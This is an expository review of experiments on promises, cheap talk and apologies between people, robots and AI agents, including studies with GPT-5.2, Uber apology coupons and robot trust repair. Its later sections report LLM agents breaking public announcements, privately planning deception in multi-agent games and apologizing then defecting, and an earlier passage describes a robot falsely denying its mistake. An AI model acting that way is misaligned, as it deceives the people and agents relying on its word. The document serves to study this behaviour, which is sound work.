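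A more recent experiment makes it doubtful that dishonesty is useful. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, and the rest against each other. The participants knew what they were playing with. Each played seven matches, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after every round. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so it was much more reliable than the fair persona. The table shows how often participants cooperated:

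| Partner and chance to chat | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, no chat** | 49% |
| **GPT-5.2, one chat before each match** | 84% |
| **GPT-5.2, chat before every round** | 85% |
| **Another person, chat before every round** | 76% |

GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a human partner without breaking many promises. Unlike the cooperative persona, it retaliated. When there was no chat, it answered a defection with an average of 2.4 rounds of defection. People may cooperate less with a machine they can exploit safely, whether or not it is honest, which would explain the results of both experiments. In the repeated game, GPT-5.2 could be honest and still hard to exploit because it could retaliate in later rounds. An agent that always keeps its promises can't do this in a single-round game.

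The 8-point difference from human partners was just short of statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. The comparison is also imperfect because participants who played each other had 40 seconds to chat, while those who chatted with GPT-5.2 had 120. The GPT-5.2 chat group was at a different university from both the human pairs and the group that played GPT-5.2 without chatting. Anwar and Georgalos think that this had little effect, since the students and procedures were similar. They didn't test pairs of people without chat, so the experiment can't show how large the machine penalty would have been in that case.

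The increase from 49 to 84 per cent is nonetheless too large for a change of campus to explain. It also agrees with an earlier study by Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2018), in which a program that sent people ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to about the level found between people.

Communication doesn't always make people as cooperative with machines as they are with each other. In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov let some participants talk to their partner before a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Talking increased cooperation with the language model and with people by about the same amount, so cooperation with the model remained 10 to 15 percentage points lower. People can take advantage of the machine more easily in a single round because they don't have to worry about what it will do next.

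### Which reasons for keeping a promise still apply

In a repeated game, people may keep a promise just because they want their partner to go on cooperating. This reason applies equally when the partner is a machine, as long as the machine remembers and responds. It probably explains much of the cooperation with GPT-5.2. One conversation was enough to establish that cooperation, and further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that little was left to discuss because GPT-5.2 had stated a simple rule and was following it.

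People also seem ready to believe a machine's promise. Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on machines as much as on other people, and Karpus's participants expected an AI to cooperate as often as a human would. People who like to cooperate with cooperative partners can therefore respond to a machine's promise as they would to a person's. But people who want to exploit a cooperative partner can act on the same belief.

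It is less clear whether people feel bound by their promises to machines. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people break promises to computers more easily than promises to humans, and the students in Wang's experiment also broke promises to AI agents more easily. The difference is one of degree, since some students kept their promises even though they would never meet the agent again.

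Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept promises to cooperate 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but carried out threats to punish only half the time. These figures combine statements by people and by GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 wrote nearly all of them. People made only about 23 of the roughly 440 pre-match promises to cooperate if the partner did too, so the high figure mainly shows that GPT-5.2 kept its promises. People made plenty of simpler promises, such as to cooperate in the next round, but the figures don't show how often they kept those.

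Vanberg's design could show whether making a promise to a machine in itself makes people more likely to cooperate. Participants would promise a machine that they would cooperate, and the experimenter would then switch some of them to a second machine that had received the same promise from someone else. If they cooperated less after the switch, as Vanberg's participants did, their own promise to the first machine must have mattered to them. None of the experiments with machines described here used this design.

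Guilt is the reason for cooperating that is most likely to weaken when the partner is a machine. In the example with Ana and Ben, Ben cooperates because he can imagine her disappointment. If he thinks a machine can't be disappointed, its promise gives him no reason to feel guilty, and he takes the extra $4. People felt less guilt toward machines in Karpus's experiment and in the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, which is consistent with this, though few of those studies involved promises.

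People also feel less obliged to machines outside the laboratory. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), Reddit users received awards from an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot. Users were significantly less likely to write back to the bot, and most of the replies were thank-you messages. Thanking someone is a very small way to return a favour, so this is weak evidence of what people would do with money at stake.

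Guilt might still lead people to keep a promise to a machine when it acts for a person. A buyer who promises Muse to collect a keyboard and then doesn't turn up lets down the seller. Most of the experiments with AI agents gave participants no such person to think about, so they may underestimate how often people would keep promises made through an agent when they remember whom it represents.

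## How people respond to apologies from people and from machines

In the models of apology, players forgive as soon as they receive the payment. Real people also consider whether the harm was an accident, whether the apology is sincere and whether the harm will happen again. Some researchers ask people how much they like an apology, others ask how much they trust the apologizer afterwards, and a few observe what people do next. The results can differ, because people may like an apology without trusting the apologizer again, or say they trust somebody without acting on it.

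### Free apologies between people

People respond to apologies even though anyone can say sorry for free, whether or not they meant to cause harm. In a laboratory experiment, Fischbacher and Utikal (2013), in *On the acceptance of apologies*, let participants decide whether to apologize after harming someone. Participants apologized most when they feared punishment and when the victim couldn't easily tell what they had intended. In these unclear cases, victims expected an apology and punished less when they got one. When the harm was clearly deliberate, apologizing led to much more punishment than saying nothing.

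A free apology can carry some information if people apologize more often for accidents than for harm they did on purpose. Suppose that 50 of 100 harmful acts are accidents, and that people apologize after 80 per cent of the accidents and 40 per cent of the deliberate acts:

| | Accidents | Deliberate acts | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| **Silence** | 10 | 30 | 25% |

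Before hearing anything, the victim puts the chance that the harm was an accident at 50 per cent. An apology raises that estimate by 17 points and silence lowers it by 25, so in this example silence changes the estimate more than an apology does. That would explain why victims punish people who don't apologize. If the harm was obviously deliberate, an apology can't change the estimate, and the victim may see it as an attempt to escape punishment.

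*Neural Correlates of Receiving an Apology and Active Forgiveness* (Strang, Utikal and colleagues, 2014) used a similar game with real money. Player A answers a multiple-choice question. If the answer is right, A and B get 100 points each. If it is wrong, B gets 50 and A gets 110, or 140 if B forgives A. A therefore earns more by answering wrongly, and B can't tell whether A did so on purpose.

Thirty-two people played the role of B while lying in a brain scanner. Each saw 90 wrong answers and learned that A had sent an apology for half of them, but not what the apologies contained. On average, they forgave 59 per cent of the wrong answers that came with an apology and 25 per cent of those that did not.

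B's forgiveness was generous, because most of A's wrong answers were probably deliberate. The A players got 54 per cent of their questions wrong, while people who earned money for correct answers in a separate test got only 13 per cent wrong. If both groups knew the same amount, about three-quarters of the A players' mistakes were intentional. But B could forgive without reducing B's own payoff.

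Forgiving is riskier when two players have to keep playing. In the donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, suppose Ana has defected once and Ben can either cooperate again or stop playing. If her defection was an accident, he gains a point in every remaining round. If it was deliberate, he loses one more point and then stops. With one round left, he should continue only if he thinks an accident is more likely than not. With the table's numbers, he would continue if she apologized and stop if she said nothing. With ten rounds left, a 9 per cent chance that it was an accident is enough, so he should continue whether or not she apologizes. In this example, an apology that loses Ana no points changes his decision only if he expects fewer than three more rounds.

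### What a costly apology adds

The psychologists Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe (2009) argued that people find an apology more convincing if it requires a sacrifice from the apologizer, because only somebody who values the relationship has a reason to make one. They asked people to imagine being wronged by someone whose intentions were unclear. An apology that involved a sacrifice seemed more sincere and made people more willing to forgive. In a preliminary study in which the harm was clearly unintended, such apologies still seemed more sincere, but people were just as willing to forgive after an apology that involved little or no sacrifice.

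Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) tried to replicate this pattern with 790 Japanese workers. In one of their four scenarios, a friend sends you several messages while you are at work, and your boss catches you replying and yells at you. The friend then either travels for more than two hours that night to apologize or apologizes the next time you meet. In some versions the friend didn't know you were working, in others the friend knew and kept messaging, and in the rest it is unclear whether the friend knew.

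The replication did not reproduce the earlier result. Costly apologies increased forgiveness in all three versions, including the one in which the harm was clearly unintended. The cost accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in how sincere the apology seemed, but only 7 per cent of the variation in forgiveness. Ohtsubo and Higuchi suspect that the earlier study missed the effect on forgiveness because the effect is small and because people who know the harm was an accident are already inclined to forgive.

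The friend's journey gave the victim nothing, so people can value the effort behind an apology even when it doesn't compensate them. However, the friend who travelled also apologized sooner, which may explain part of the difference. Apologies that took more effort also helped when the friend had knowingly caused trouble, whereas Fischbacher and Utikal found that apologies for deliberate harm backfired. These results don't necessarily conflict, because everyone in Ohtsubo and Higuchi's study read about some kind of apology, so the study didn't compare apologizing with staying silent.

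All of these reactions were also hypothetical. Researchers have to follow people who can leave a relationship to find out whether an apology keeps it going.

### Late rides on Uber

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, tested apologies on 1.5 million customers of the ride-hailing company Uber, where three of the four researchers worked. Customers entered the experiment when a trip was among the most delayed 5 per cent in their city, which usually meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes after the estimated time. A comparison with similar customers had suggested that people spend 5 to 10 per cent less with Uber after arriving very late.

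An hour after the late trip, Uber sent an email to customers in seven of eight randomly chosen groups. Three groups received only words: a basic apology, an admission that Uber's estimate was wrong, or an apology with a promise to work on more reliable arrival times. Three more received the same messages with a $5 coupon for a future trip. One group received the coupon without an apology, and a control group received neither. The table shows how spending in each group differed from spending in the control group, after subtracting the value of any coupons that customers used:

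| Email | First 7 days | First 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Coupon only** | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| **Basic apology** | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| **Basic apology and coupon** | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| **Admission of fault** | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| **Admission of fault and coupon** | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| **Promise to improve** | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| **Promise to improve and coupon** | +0.8% | −0.6% |

The margins of error are about 1 percentage point for most groups and about 1.5 for the two that received a promise. None of the apologies without a coupon had a significant effect in the first week, but Halperin and colleagues report that apologizing without a coupon had a significantly negative effect by the end of the 84 days. The coupon increased spending in the first week by more than its value, and adding an apology made no clear difference. Even the best result recovered only a small part of the 5 to 10 per cent that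 a very late trip seems to cost Uber.

Since the words added so little, the coupon may have worked as an ordinary discount. Halperin and colleagues compared it with a $5 promotion that Uber sent at random times, and found that net spending was 8.3 per cent lower with the random promotion than with the coupon that followed a late trip. The comparison isn't quite fair, because customers could use the random promotion several times within a week, and each use reduced their net spending. An experiment at Via, a competitor, provides better evidence that the timing matters. Maxime Cohen and colleagues (2018) found that $5 after a bad ride increased net spending there, while neither $5 at a random time nor an apology without money had a significant effect.

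A company that offers a coupon pays only if the customer comes back, whereas a player who apologizes in the models loses the apology cost γ at once, whatever the partner does next. The coupon is therefore partly a reward for coming back, which may be one reason it works.

Apologies and coupons worked best after trips that were either extremely late or only slightly late by the experiment's standards, and worst after trips in between. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this pattern because a reliable company will sometimes be slightly late, and an extreme delay probably comes from traffic or weather, but a moderate delay looks most like the company's own fault. This resembles the laboratory result that an apology helps when the victim is unsure whom or what to blame.

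### Why the third apology backfired

Some customers had more late trips during the experiment. Halperin and colleagues sent another apology to a random half of a subgroup of customers after the second late trip, and did the same after the third. The first apology with a coupon had raised net spending by about 2 per cent over the following week. A second apology made no significant difference. Customers who received a third spent significantly less than customers who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. They also took fewer rides, so the discount doesn't explain the drop in spending.

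Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers treat an apology as a promise to do better. In their account, there is an unspoken deal that the customer will stay after an apology but leave after another failure. If a reliable company fails on one ride in twenty and an unreliable one on three in ten, the reliable company can expect about 20 more rides after apologizing, including the one on which it next fails, while the unreliable company can expect only about three. An unreliable company may do better to say nothing and hope the customer is patient. Even an apology that costs no money can therefore signal that a company is reliable, if the customer will judge the next failure more harshly because of it.

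This explanation is incomplete, because the same promise was broken for customers who received a third apology without a coupon, and that apology had no significant effect. Customers opened only about 30 per cent of the emails on average, so they may have been more likely to notice the ones that offered $5 in the subject line.

The low number of readers also weakens the evidence that words don't work. If an email affected only the people who opened it, its effect on them was about three times its average effect on the whole group. Given the margin of error, the experiment can't rule out that reading the basic apology increased a customer's spending by as much as 6 per cent in the first week.

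### When words work better than money

Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2010) studied unhappy customers on an auction website, who received either an apology or an offer of money. According to Strang and colleagues, customers who got the apology forgave nearly twice as often as those offered money.

Halperin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they describe as speculative. The first is that forgiving a seller on the auction site meant changing a rating, which took almost no effort, while forgiving Uber meant spending money on another ride. The second is that the auction customers received the money only in exchange for changing their rating, so it may have felt like a bribe, whereas Uber's coupon was a gift, although customers had to take another ride to use it.

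The results of Strang and colleagues' game fit the first explanation, since forgiving was free there too and words more than doubled forgiveness. Words may be enough to change a judgment, but a victim who has to risk something again may want better evidence. An experiment could separate the two explanations by offering the auction customers money unconditionally. If they still forgave less often than after an apology, feeling bribed couldn't be the reason.

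The distinction matters for cases like the one in Toronto, where the buyer could punish Muse only with a bad rating. An apology alone might have persuaded the buyer to withdraw the rating, but not that a second trip to Robb's building was worthwhile.

### Which machine apologies people like

Victims can learn something from an apology that requires no sacrifice only if some people who cause harm don't apologize. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who's Sorry Now* that people often struggle to apologize, but chatbots do not. Users may care less about whether a machine meant to cause harm than about whether it will fail again, but the same reasoning applies. If reliable and unreliable chatbots both apologize after every mistake, an apology doesn't help the user tell them apart.

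What the chatbot says beyond "sorry" might still be useful. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologized and corrected it. The participants compared three kinds of apology: a rote one that consisted only of "I'm sorry", an explanatory one that described how the mistake had happened, and an empathic one that acknowledged how the mistake might have affected the user.

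| Chatbot's mistake | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| **Giving the wrong time for a booking** | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| **Suggesting careers based on a gender stereotype** | Empathic; no significant difference between the others |
| **Inventing a reference to a research article** | No significant preference |

About half the time, people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Others rejected it as unnecessary detail or an excuse. This complaint was important in the gender stereotype case, where the chatbot attributed its suggestion to biases in its training data and some participants thought it was shifting the blame. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short.

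The participants evaluated somebody else's conversation. The researchers wrote the explanations, so participants had no reason to wonder whether a chatbot's account of its own mistake was accurate. The correction always worked, and the fictional user always thanked the chatbot for it. The results can help a designer choose between apologies, but they don't show that apologizing is better than just fixing the mistake, because participants couldn't choose a correction without an apology.

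Many participants also doubted that a chatbot could take responsibility. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether chatbots control their actions, about 40 per cent of the explanations described them as programs that only follow their code, and 31 per cent held the people who make or use them responsible. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose account of apologies the study draws on, argues that a full apology must come from someone in a position to accept the blame. For many users, that would be the company or the person using the agent.

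Taking the blame can still improve people's opinion of a machine. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study with 37 participants, people found AI agents more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted blame and apologized sincerely than when they blamed others.

Okada, Kimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Two is better than one*, tried to make a robot's apology look like it took more effort by adding a second robot. They showed 168 people in Japan two videos of a robot waiter that drops a customer's ice cream, apologizes, and offers a free replacement. In one, another robot comes over and apologizes too. More participants preferred the double apology than preferred the single one or had no preference. Participants also rated the robots and the shop higher after the double apology on all eight scales, including forgiveness, trust and intention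 to use the service.

Okada and colleagues report effects of 0.56 to 0.83 standard deviations, but their test statistics imply effects of only about 0.2 to 0.5. Every participant saw both videos, which made the difference between them obvious. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants thought the double apology demanded more of the robots, so the robots may have done better for another reason, such as appearing more polite. In a second survey, with 430 people, Okada and colleagues varied what the other robot did. Participants were most forgiving, and found the robots most competent and reliable, when the other robot not only apologized but also solved part of the customer's problem by cleaning up the mess.

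### Whether an apology restores trust in a machine

People can like a machine's apology and still doubt that the machine will do better. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley et al., 2024), a review of research, cites an early study in which an apology made a machine likeable again but only partly restored people's opinion of its intelligence. Researchers measure trust more directly by asking people how much they trust the machine before a mistake and again after the apology.

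In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 people loaded boxes with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked each one against a serial number. In four of the five groups, the robot brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake, it apologized, promised to do better, denied the mistake or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth group, it made no mistakes.

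Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as feeling fear or joy. With each additional point on this scale, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favourable if the robot apologized. If it said nothing, the difference was only 0.15 points and not statistically significant. The effect of promises didn't depend on whether people saw the robot as conscious. Whether people thought the robot could plan and control itself didn't matter for any of the responses.

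Esterwood and Robert randomly assigned the robot's response but not what people believed about its mind, so people who attribute feelings to robots may differ from others in ways that also make them more forgiving. Still, the result fits earlier evidence that people feel less guilty about exploiting machines. Someone who doesn't believe a robot can feel regret has little reason to take its expression of regret seriously.

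Ashktorab and colleagues found that participants who thought chatbots had less capacity to think, feel and act morally were more likely to prefer the empathic apology. This at first seems to contradict the previous point, but the participants were choosing the best of several apologies, which people can do without finding any of them convincing.

Denials also worked better on people who saw the robot as conscious, and this effect was almost as strong as it was for apologies. In the denial, the robot falsely claimed that it had picked the correct box and that something else must have gone wrong. People's trust may therefore recover for reasons unrelated to whether a machine deserves it. Esterwood and Robert discuss the possibility that designers could use this by making a robot seem more capable of feeling, and warn that it could deceive people into trusting a robot that won't perform any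 better.

Among people who saw the robot as highly conscious, apologies and denials still worked after repeated mistakes. Uber's customers reacted differently to repeated apologies, but the situations differed. The robot's apology contained no promise to improve, so another mistake didn't break one. Its mistakes also did little harm, because participants could earn a point by catching them. The researchers measured trust by asking participants about it before and after each mistake, whereas Uber's customers had to decide whether to spend money on another ride.

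The type of machine may affect which explanation people accept. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, by Kim and Song, 193 people made a series of investment choices with an AI agent that gave them bad advice and then apologized, blaming either itself or outside circumstances. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, a human-like agent restored more trust by blaming itself, but a machine-like agent restored more by blaming the circumstances. The more effective explanation depended on what the agent looked like, not on what had caused the error, which is another reason not to treat restored trust as a sign of honesty.

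People's backgrounds may also affect how they respond to a machine's apology. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, showed participants videos of a search through abandoned buildings, in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether it was safe to continue. Halfway through, the drone gave wrong advice, then either expressed regret and explained the error or said nothing. Trust recovered significantly more after the apology among the 64 civilians, but not among the 65 military participants.

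Kox and colleagues suggest that organizational culture may explain the difference. But only about 30 people in each sample received an apology. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so it could have missed a smaller benefit among the military participants.

In one of the two searches that each participant watched, the drone also stated how certain it was of its advice, which could prepare people for mistakes. Both civilians and military participants trusted it more when it did this, and the civilians lost less trust when its advice was wrong. Unlike an apology, a stated level of certainty can help users decide when to be careful before anything has gone wrong, and they can compare it with how often the machine is right.

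### What people do after a machine apologizes

Few of these studies recorded what people did after the apology. TU Dortmund describes one exception, an online experiment with 261 people in which a conversational AI agent failed at a task and then tried to repair the damage. In some conditions it responded in a human-like way, by apologizing or asking a follow-up question. In others it explained why it had failed or what would have led to a different result. Participants' self-reported trust recovered about equally well with both approaches, but they were significantly more likely to continue using the agent after an explanation.

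The researchers found a difference between apologies and explanations only because they asked about more than trust. Perhaps an explanation is more useful because people can act on it. Somebody who knows why an agent misunderstood a request can phrase the next one differently. An apology doesn't help with that unless it also contains an explanation. In an earlier study, Kox and colleagues found that combining regret with an explanation worked best.

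However, an apology that restores people's reliance on a machine may not restore their cooperation with it, because people seem as willing to rely on machines as on other people but less willing to help them. A customer who asks a chatbot another question wants a good answer and gains nothing by treating the chatbot badly, whereas a person in the donation game always earns more in the current round by defecting.

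None of the experiments described here tested whether an AI agent's apologies stabilize cooperation by randomizing them in a repeated game with people. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with GPT-5.2 had most of what such a test needs, including repeated play, real opponents and conversation. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there were few occasions for it to apologize.

A researcher could solve this by adding noise, so that one in ten of the agent's cooperative moves became a defection. After each slip, the agent would say nothing, apologize, or apologize and hand over some of its earnings. If the experiment kept the original seven matches, which averaged five rounds each, a participant would see up to three or four slips, and 234 participants would see up to about 800 in total. That would be enough to compare the three responses. Adding a group of human partners who apologized in the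 same ways would show whether people hold machines to a different standard.

The agent would have to follow the same strategy after every kind of apology, because otherwise participants might be responding to its later moves rather than the apology. Whether AI agents cooperate after apologizing is a separate question. Participants would also have to know who receives the agent's earnings. If nobody would otherwise receive the points, giving them to the participant is compensation but doesn't make anyone poorer, so it is weak evidence of sincerity.

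Evidence from people suggests that a payment would work better than words, at least when forgiving means taking a risk. But a machine that pays for every mistake might look easy to exploit. Wang's students defected more often against agents that always cooperated than against self-interested agents, and the participants in Makovi's experiment seemed to test supposed machines that kept rewarding them. A participant might therefore accept the payment, cooperate once and then start defecting. To find out whether apologies stabilize cooperation, researchers would have to compare how often people cooperate over the rest of the match, not just whether they forgive the agent in the next round.

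## Whether AI agents do what they say

Many of the machines in the experiments with people followed a script, but an agent built on a language model chooses both its words and its next move, so it can promise to cooperate, or apologize for defecting, and then defect. Researchers have studied this mainly in games without human players, where each agent faced other AI agents or only a description of them.

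An agent is inconsistent if it does something other than what it said it would do. It is deceptive only if it spoke in order to give its partner a false belief. For example, a person who promises to arrive at nine and misses the train is inconsistent, but it would be deceptive to make that promise in order to keep a friend waiting. Counting broken promises measures inconsistency. To show deception, researchers also need evidence of why the agent made the false statement.

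### Announcements that the models had not made

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often nine AI models broke their announcements in six one-round games. In one game, three people fish in a lake. Each catches up to 5 fish and keeps them, but if the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. In the prompt, the researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, with rates from 29 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

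Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements to the models so that every model would face the same situations. A model that departed from its announcement was departing from a sentence somebody else had written, and it misled nobody, because the other players existed only as a line in the prompt. Shi and colleagues expect that models that depart from assigned announcements would also depart from their own. That may be true, but this experiment can't show it, and in Vanberg's experiment people kept their own promises more often than somebody else's.

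The 56.6 per cent should also be compared with the rate for a model that ignores its announcement and picks whatever action looks most profitable. In a game with two options, that model's action would differ from its announcement half the time, because each option is announced equally often. In a game with six options, it would differ five times in six. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so the average is 67 per cent, which is what GPT-5-mini scored. Most of the other models kept to their announcements somewhat more often than such a model would.

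Some of the broken announcements were good for everyone. Suppose a model has announced that it will catch 2 fish, and each of the other two players has announced 4. If all three keep their word, they catch 10 fish and the lake collapses. If the model catches only 1, it saves the lake, but this still counts as a lie. The models broke their announcements about 73 per cent of the time when doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, compared with 38 per cent when it would benefit them at the group's expense.

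Shi and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind each broken announcement. They concluded that most promise-breaking happens without any stated awareness of it, though the share they counted was closer to half. The reasoning did not mention the announcement in 49.6 per cent of the 20,428 cases, and in another 4.3 per cent it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging that the model was breaking it. The share with no mention ranged from 19 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 83 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model may have left out something that affected its choice.

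Reasoning that does mention the announcement can be misleading too. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was assigned an announcement of 0 fish, caught 5, and wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". Claude had not chosen the announcement, so it must have made up this motive afterwards. Shi and colleagues nevertheless give the response as an example of the highest level of strategic awareness.

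### Private plans and public announcements

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played versions of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, read the others', and chose their actions. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

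In the main comparison, all five agents ran on the same model: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced, based on 1,000 choices for each combination of model and game:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** (the group splits the bill) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
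| **El Farol bar** (going is fun only if under half go) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Fishing** (too large a catch ruins the lake) | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** (one must volunteer or all lose) | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| **Public goods** (contributions grow and everyone shares them) | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| **Weakest link** (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranges from 0 to 98.6 per cent, but those extremes belong to different models. Claude ranges from 0 to 62 per cent and Llama from 10 to 99. Even so, nobody could predict how honest a model would be in one of these games from its record in another.

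On average across the three models, agents broke the fewest announcements in the weakest-link game, where an agent gains nothing by making others expect more effort than it will put in. All five Claude agents announced full effort and made it every time. This agrees with the theory that cheap talk works best when nobody gains by lying.

When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to. Across all single-model groups, about 79 per cent of broken announcements already differed from the action in the agent's private plan. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where less than 5 per cent of its broken announcements differed from its plan.

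This is better evidence of deception than a count of broken announcements, but the procedure encouraged deception. The agents were told to maximize their outcome, asked separately what they would do and what they would say, and assured that nobody else would see the plan. Shi and colleagues cite work by Poje and colleagues (2024) in which private deliberation increased strategic deception. The agents also saw their plan again just before acting, which may have made them more likely to follow it. Repeating the experiment without the planning stage could show how many announcements agents break when they aren't asked to plan their words and actions separately.

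### Announcing defection and then cooperating

GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their announcements in the diner's dilemma, but in opposite directions. In this game, five diners split a bill equally. Each orders either a cheap dish, which costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person eating it, or an expensive one, which costs $8 and is worth $10. Ordering the expensive dish is a form of defection, because a diner who switches to it gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, while the others pay the rest. If all five order it, each comes out only $2 ahead, compared with $3 if they all order the cheap dish.

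The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned exactly $2 per round. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned $2.99 on average. Both groups were almost completely dishonest when measured by broken announcements, but the Llama agents cooperated nearly all the time.

A Llama agent seems to have little to gain by falsely announcing that it would defect, since a diner who ends up cooperating would want the others to expect cooperation. The announcements didn't build confidence either. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the other player will definitely defect or lie, the Llama agents gave each other an average of 1.07, yet they kept cooperating. Llama's payoffs in the El Farol game suggest a similar pattern, in which agents announced that they would go to the bar and then nearly all stayed home.

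Agents can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent acted against its announcement in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second. They had stopped promising to order the cheap dish but still ordered the expensive one, so their earnings stayed at about $2 throughout.

In the public goods game, agents came to keep most of their announcements, but this did not always mean they cooperated much. Each player has 5 tokens, and the pot grows by half before it is shared equally, so average earnings equal 5 plus half the average contribution. Both GPT and Claude agents broke nearly every announcement in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. By then the GPT agents earned an average of 5.03, which means they contributed almost nothing, while the Claude agents earned 6.07, which means they contributed about 2 of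 their 5 tokens.

### When different models play together

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents among others that ran on a different model. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first did badly:

| Other four diners | Llama agent earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | $0.02 | $2.62 |

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpret announcements. Llama appears to treat them as commitments and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will. GPT and Claude appear to treat them as non-binding and order the expensive dish anyway. When the Llama agent announced last, after hearing everyone else, it earned even less.

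The payoffs suggest that the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude. Deception explains the Llama agent's losses fairly well in the GPT groups, where the majority deceived about 79 per cent of the time, but less well in the Claude groups, where the majority did so only 14 per cent of the time. The Claude agents had usually said that they would order the expensive dish, and the Llama agent still ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds. It may have lost mainly because it was more willing to cooperate, whatever the others announced. Agents in the all-Llama groups also ordered the cheap dish although everyone had announced the expensive one.

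The gap also depended on how many agents of each kind were in the group. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the others, but with three Claude agents, they earned $2.70 less. GPT and Claude agents playing together earned the same. The gaps were much smaller in the public goods game than in the diner's dilemma. A company that combines agents from different developers therefore can't rely on how each model behaves among its own copies, or even on a test with one mixture.

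Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the Llama agent the same history each time and randomly varying what the others announce. If it orders the cheap dish equally often whichever dish they announce, it isn't following their announcements.

### What agents do after they apologize

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied apologies between AI agents. The group includes Han, who developed many of the apology models. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, either GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3.

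The prompt told each agent what had happened in a prisoner's dilemma round that it had not actually played, for example that it had defected while its partner cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason, such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's answers, both chose whether to cooperate in one final round. Apologies were free in 8,160 of the study's 8,640 trials, and in most of those the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologized after it.

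The table shows what happened after an agent had exploited its partner and offered a free apology:

| Model | Apologizing agent cooperated | Partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 99% | 46% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 96% | 66% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 73% | 76% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 48% | 21% |

Two of the models almost always did what they said they would, and a third did so no more than about half the time. But following through was not enough to restore cooperation. The Gemini agents almost always cooperated after apologizing, yet their partners, which ran on the same model, defected more than half the time.

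Claude's apologies gave some information about whether it would cooperate. After exploiting its partner, a Claude agent then cooperated 73 per cent of the time if it apologized and 41 per cent if it said nothing. GPT and Gemini apologized after almost every defection of their own, so there were hardly any cases without an apology to compare. A partner who knew GPT or Gemini could expect it to cooperate, but because of that knowledge rather than the apology.

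Mistral agents were sometimes less likely to cooperate when they apologized. After a round in which both agents had defected, they cooperated 49 per cent of the time if they apologized and 94 per cent if they didn't. They also apologized after being exploited. In all 30 such trials where the prompt gave no earlier history, both agents apologized and then defected.

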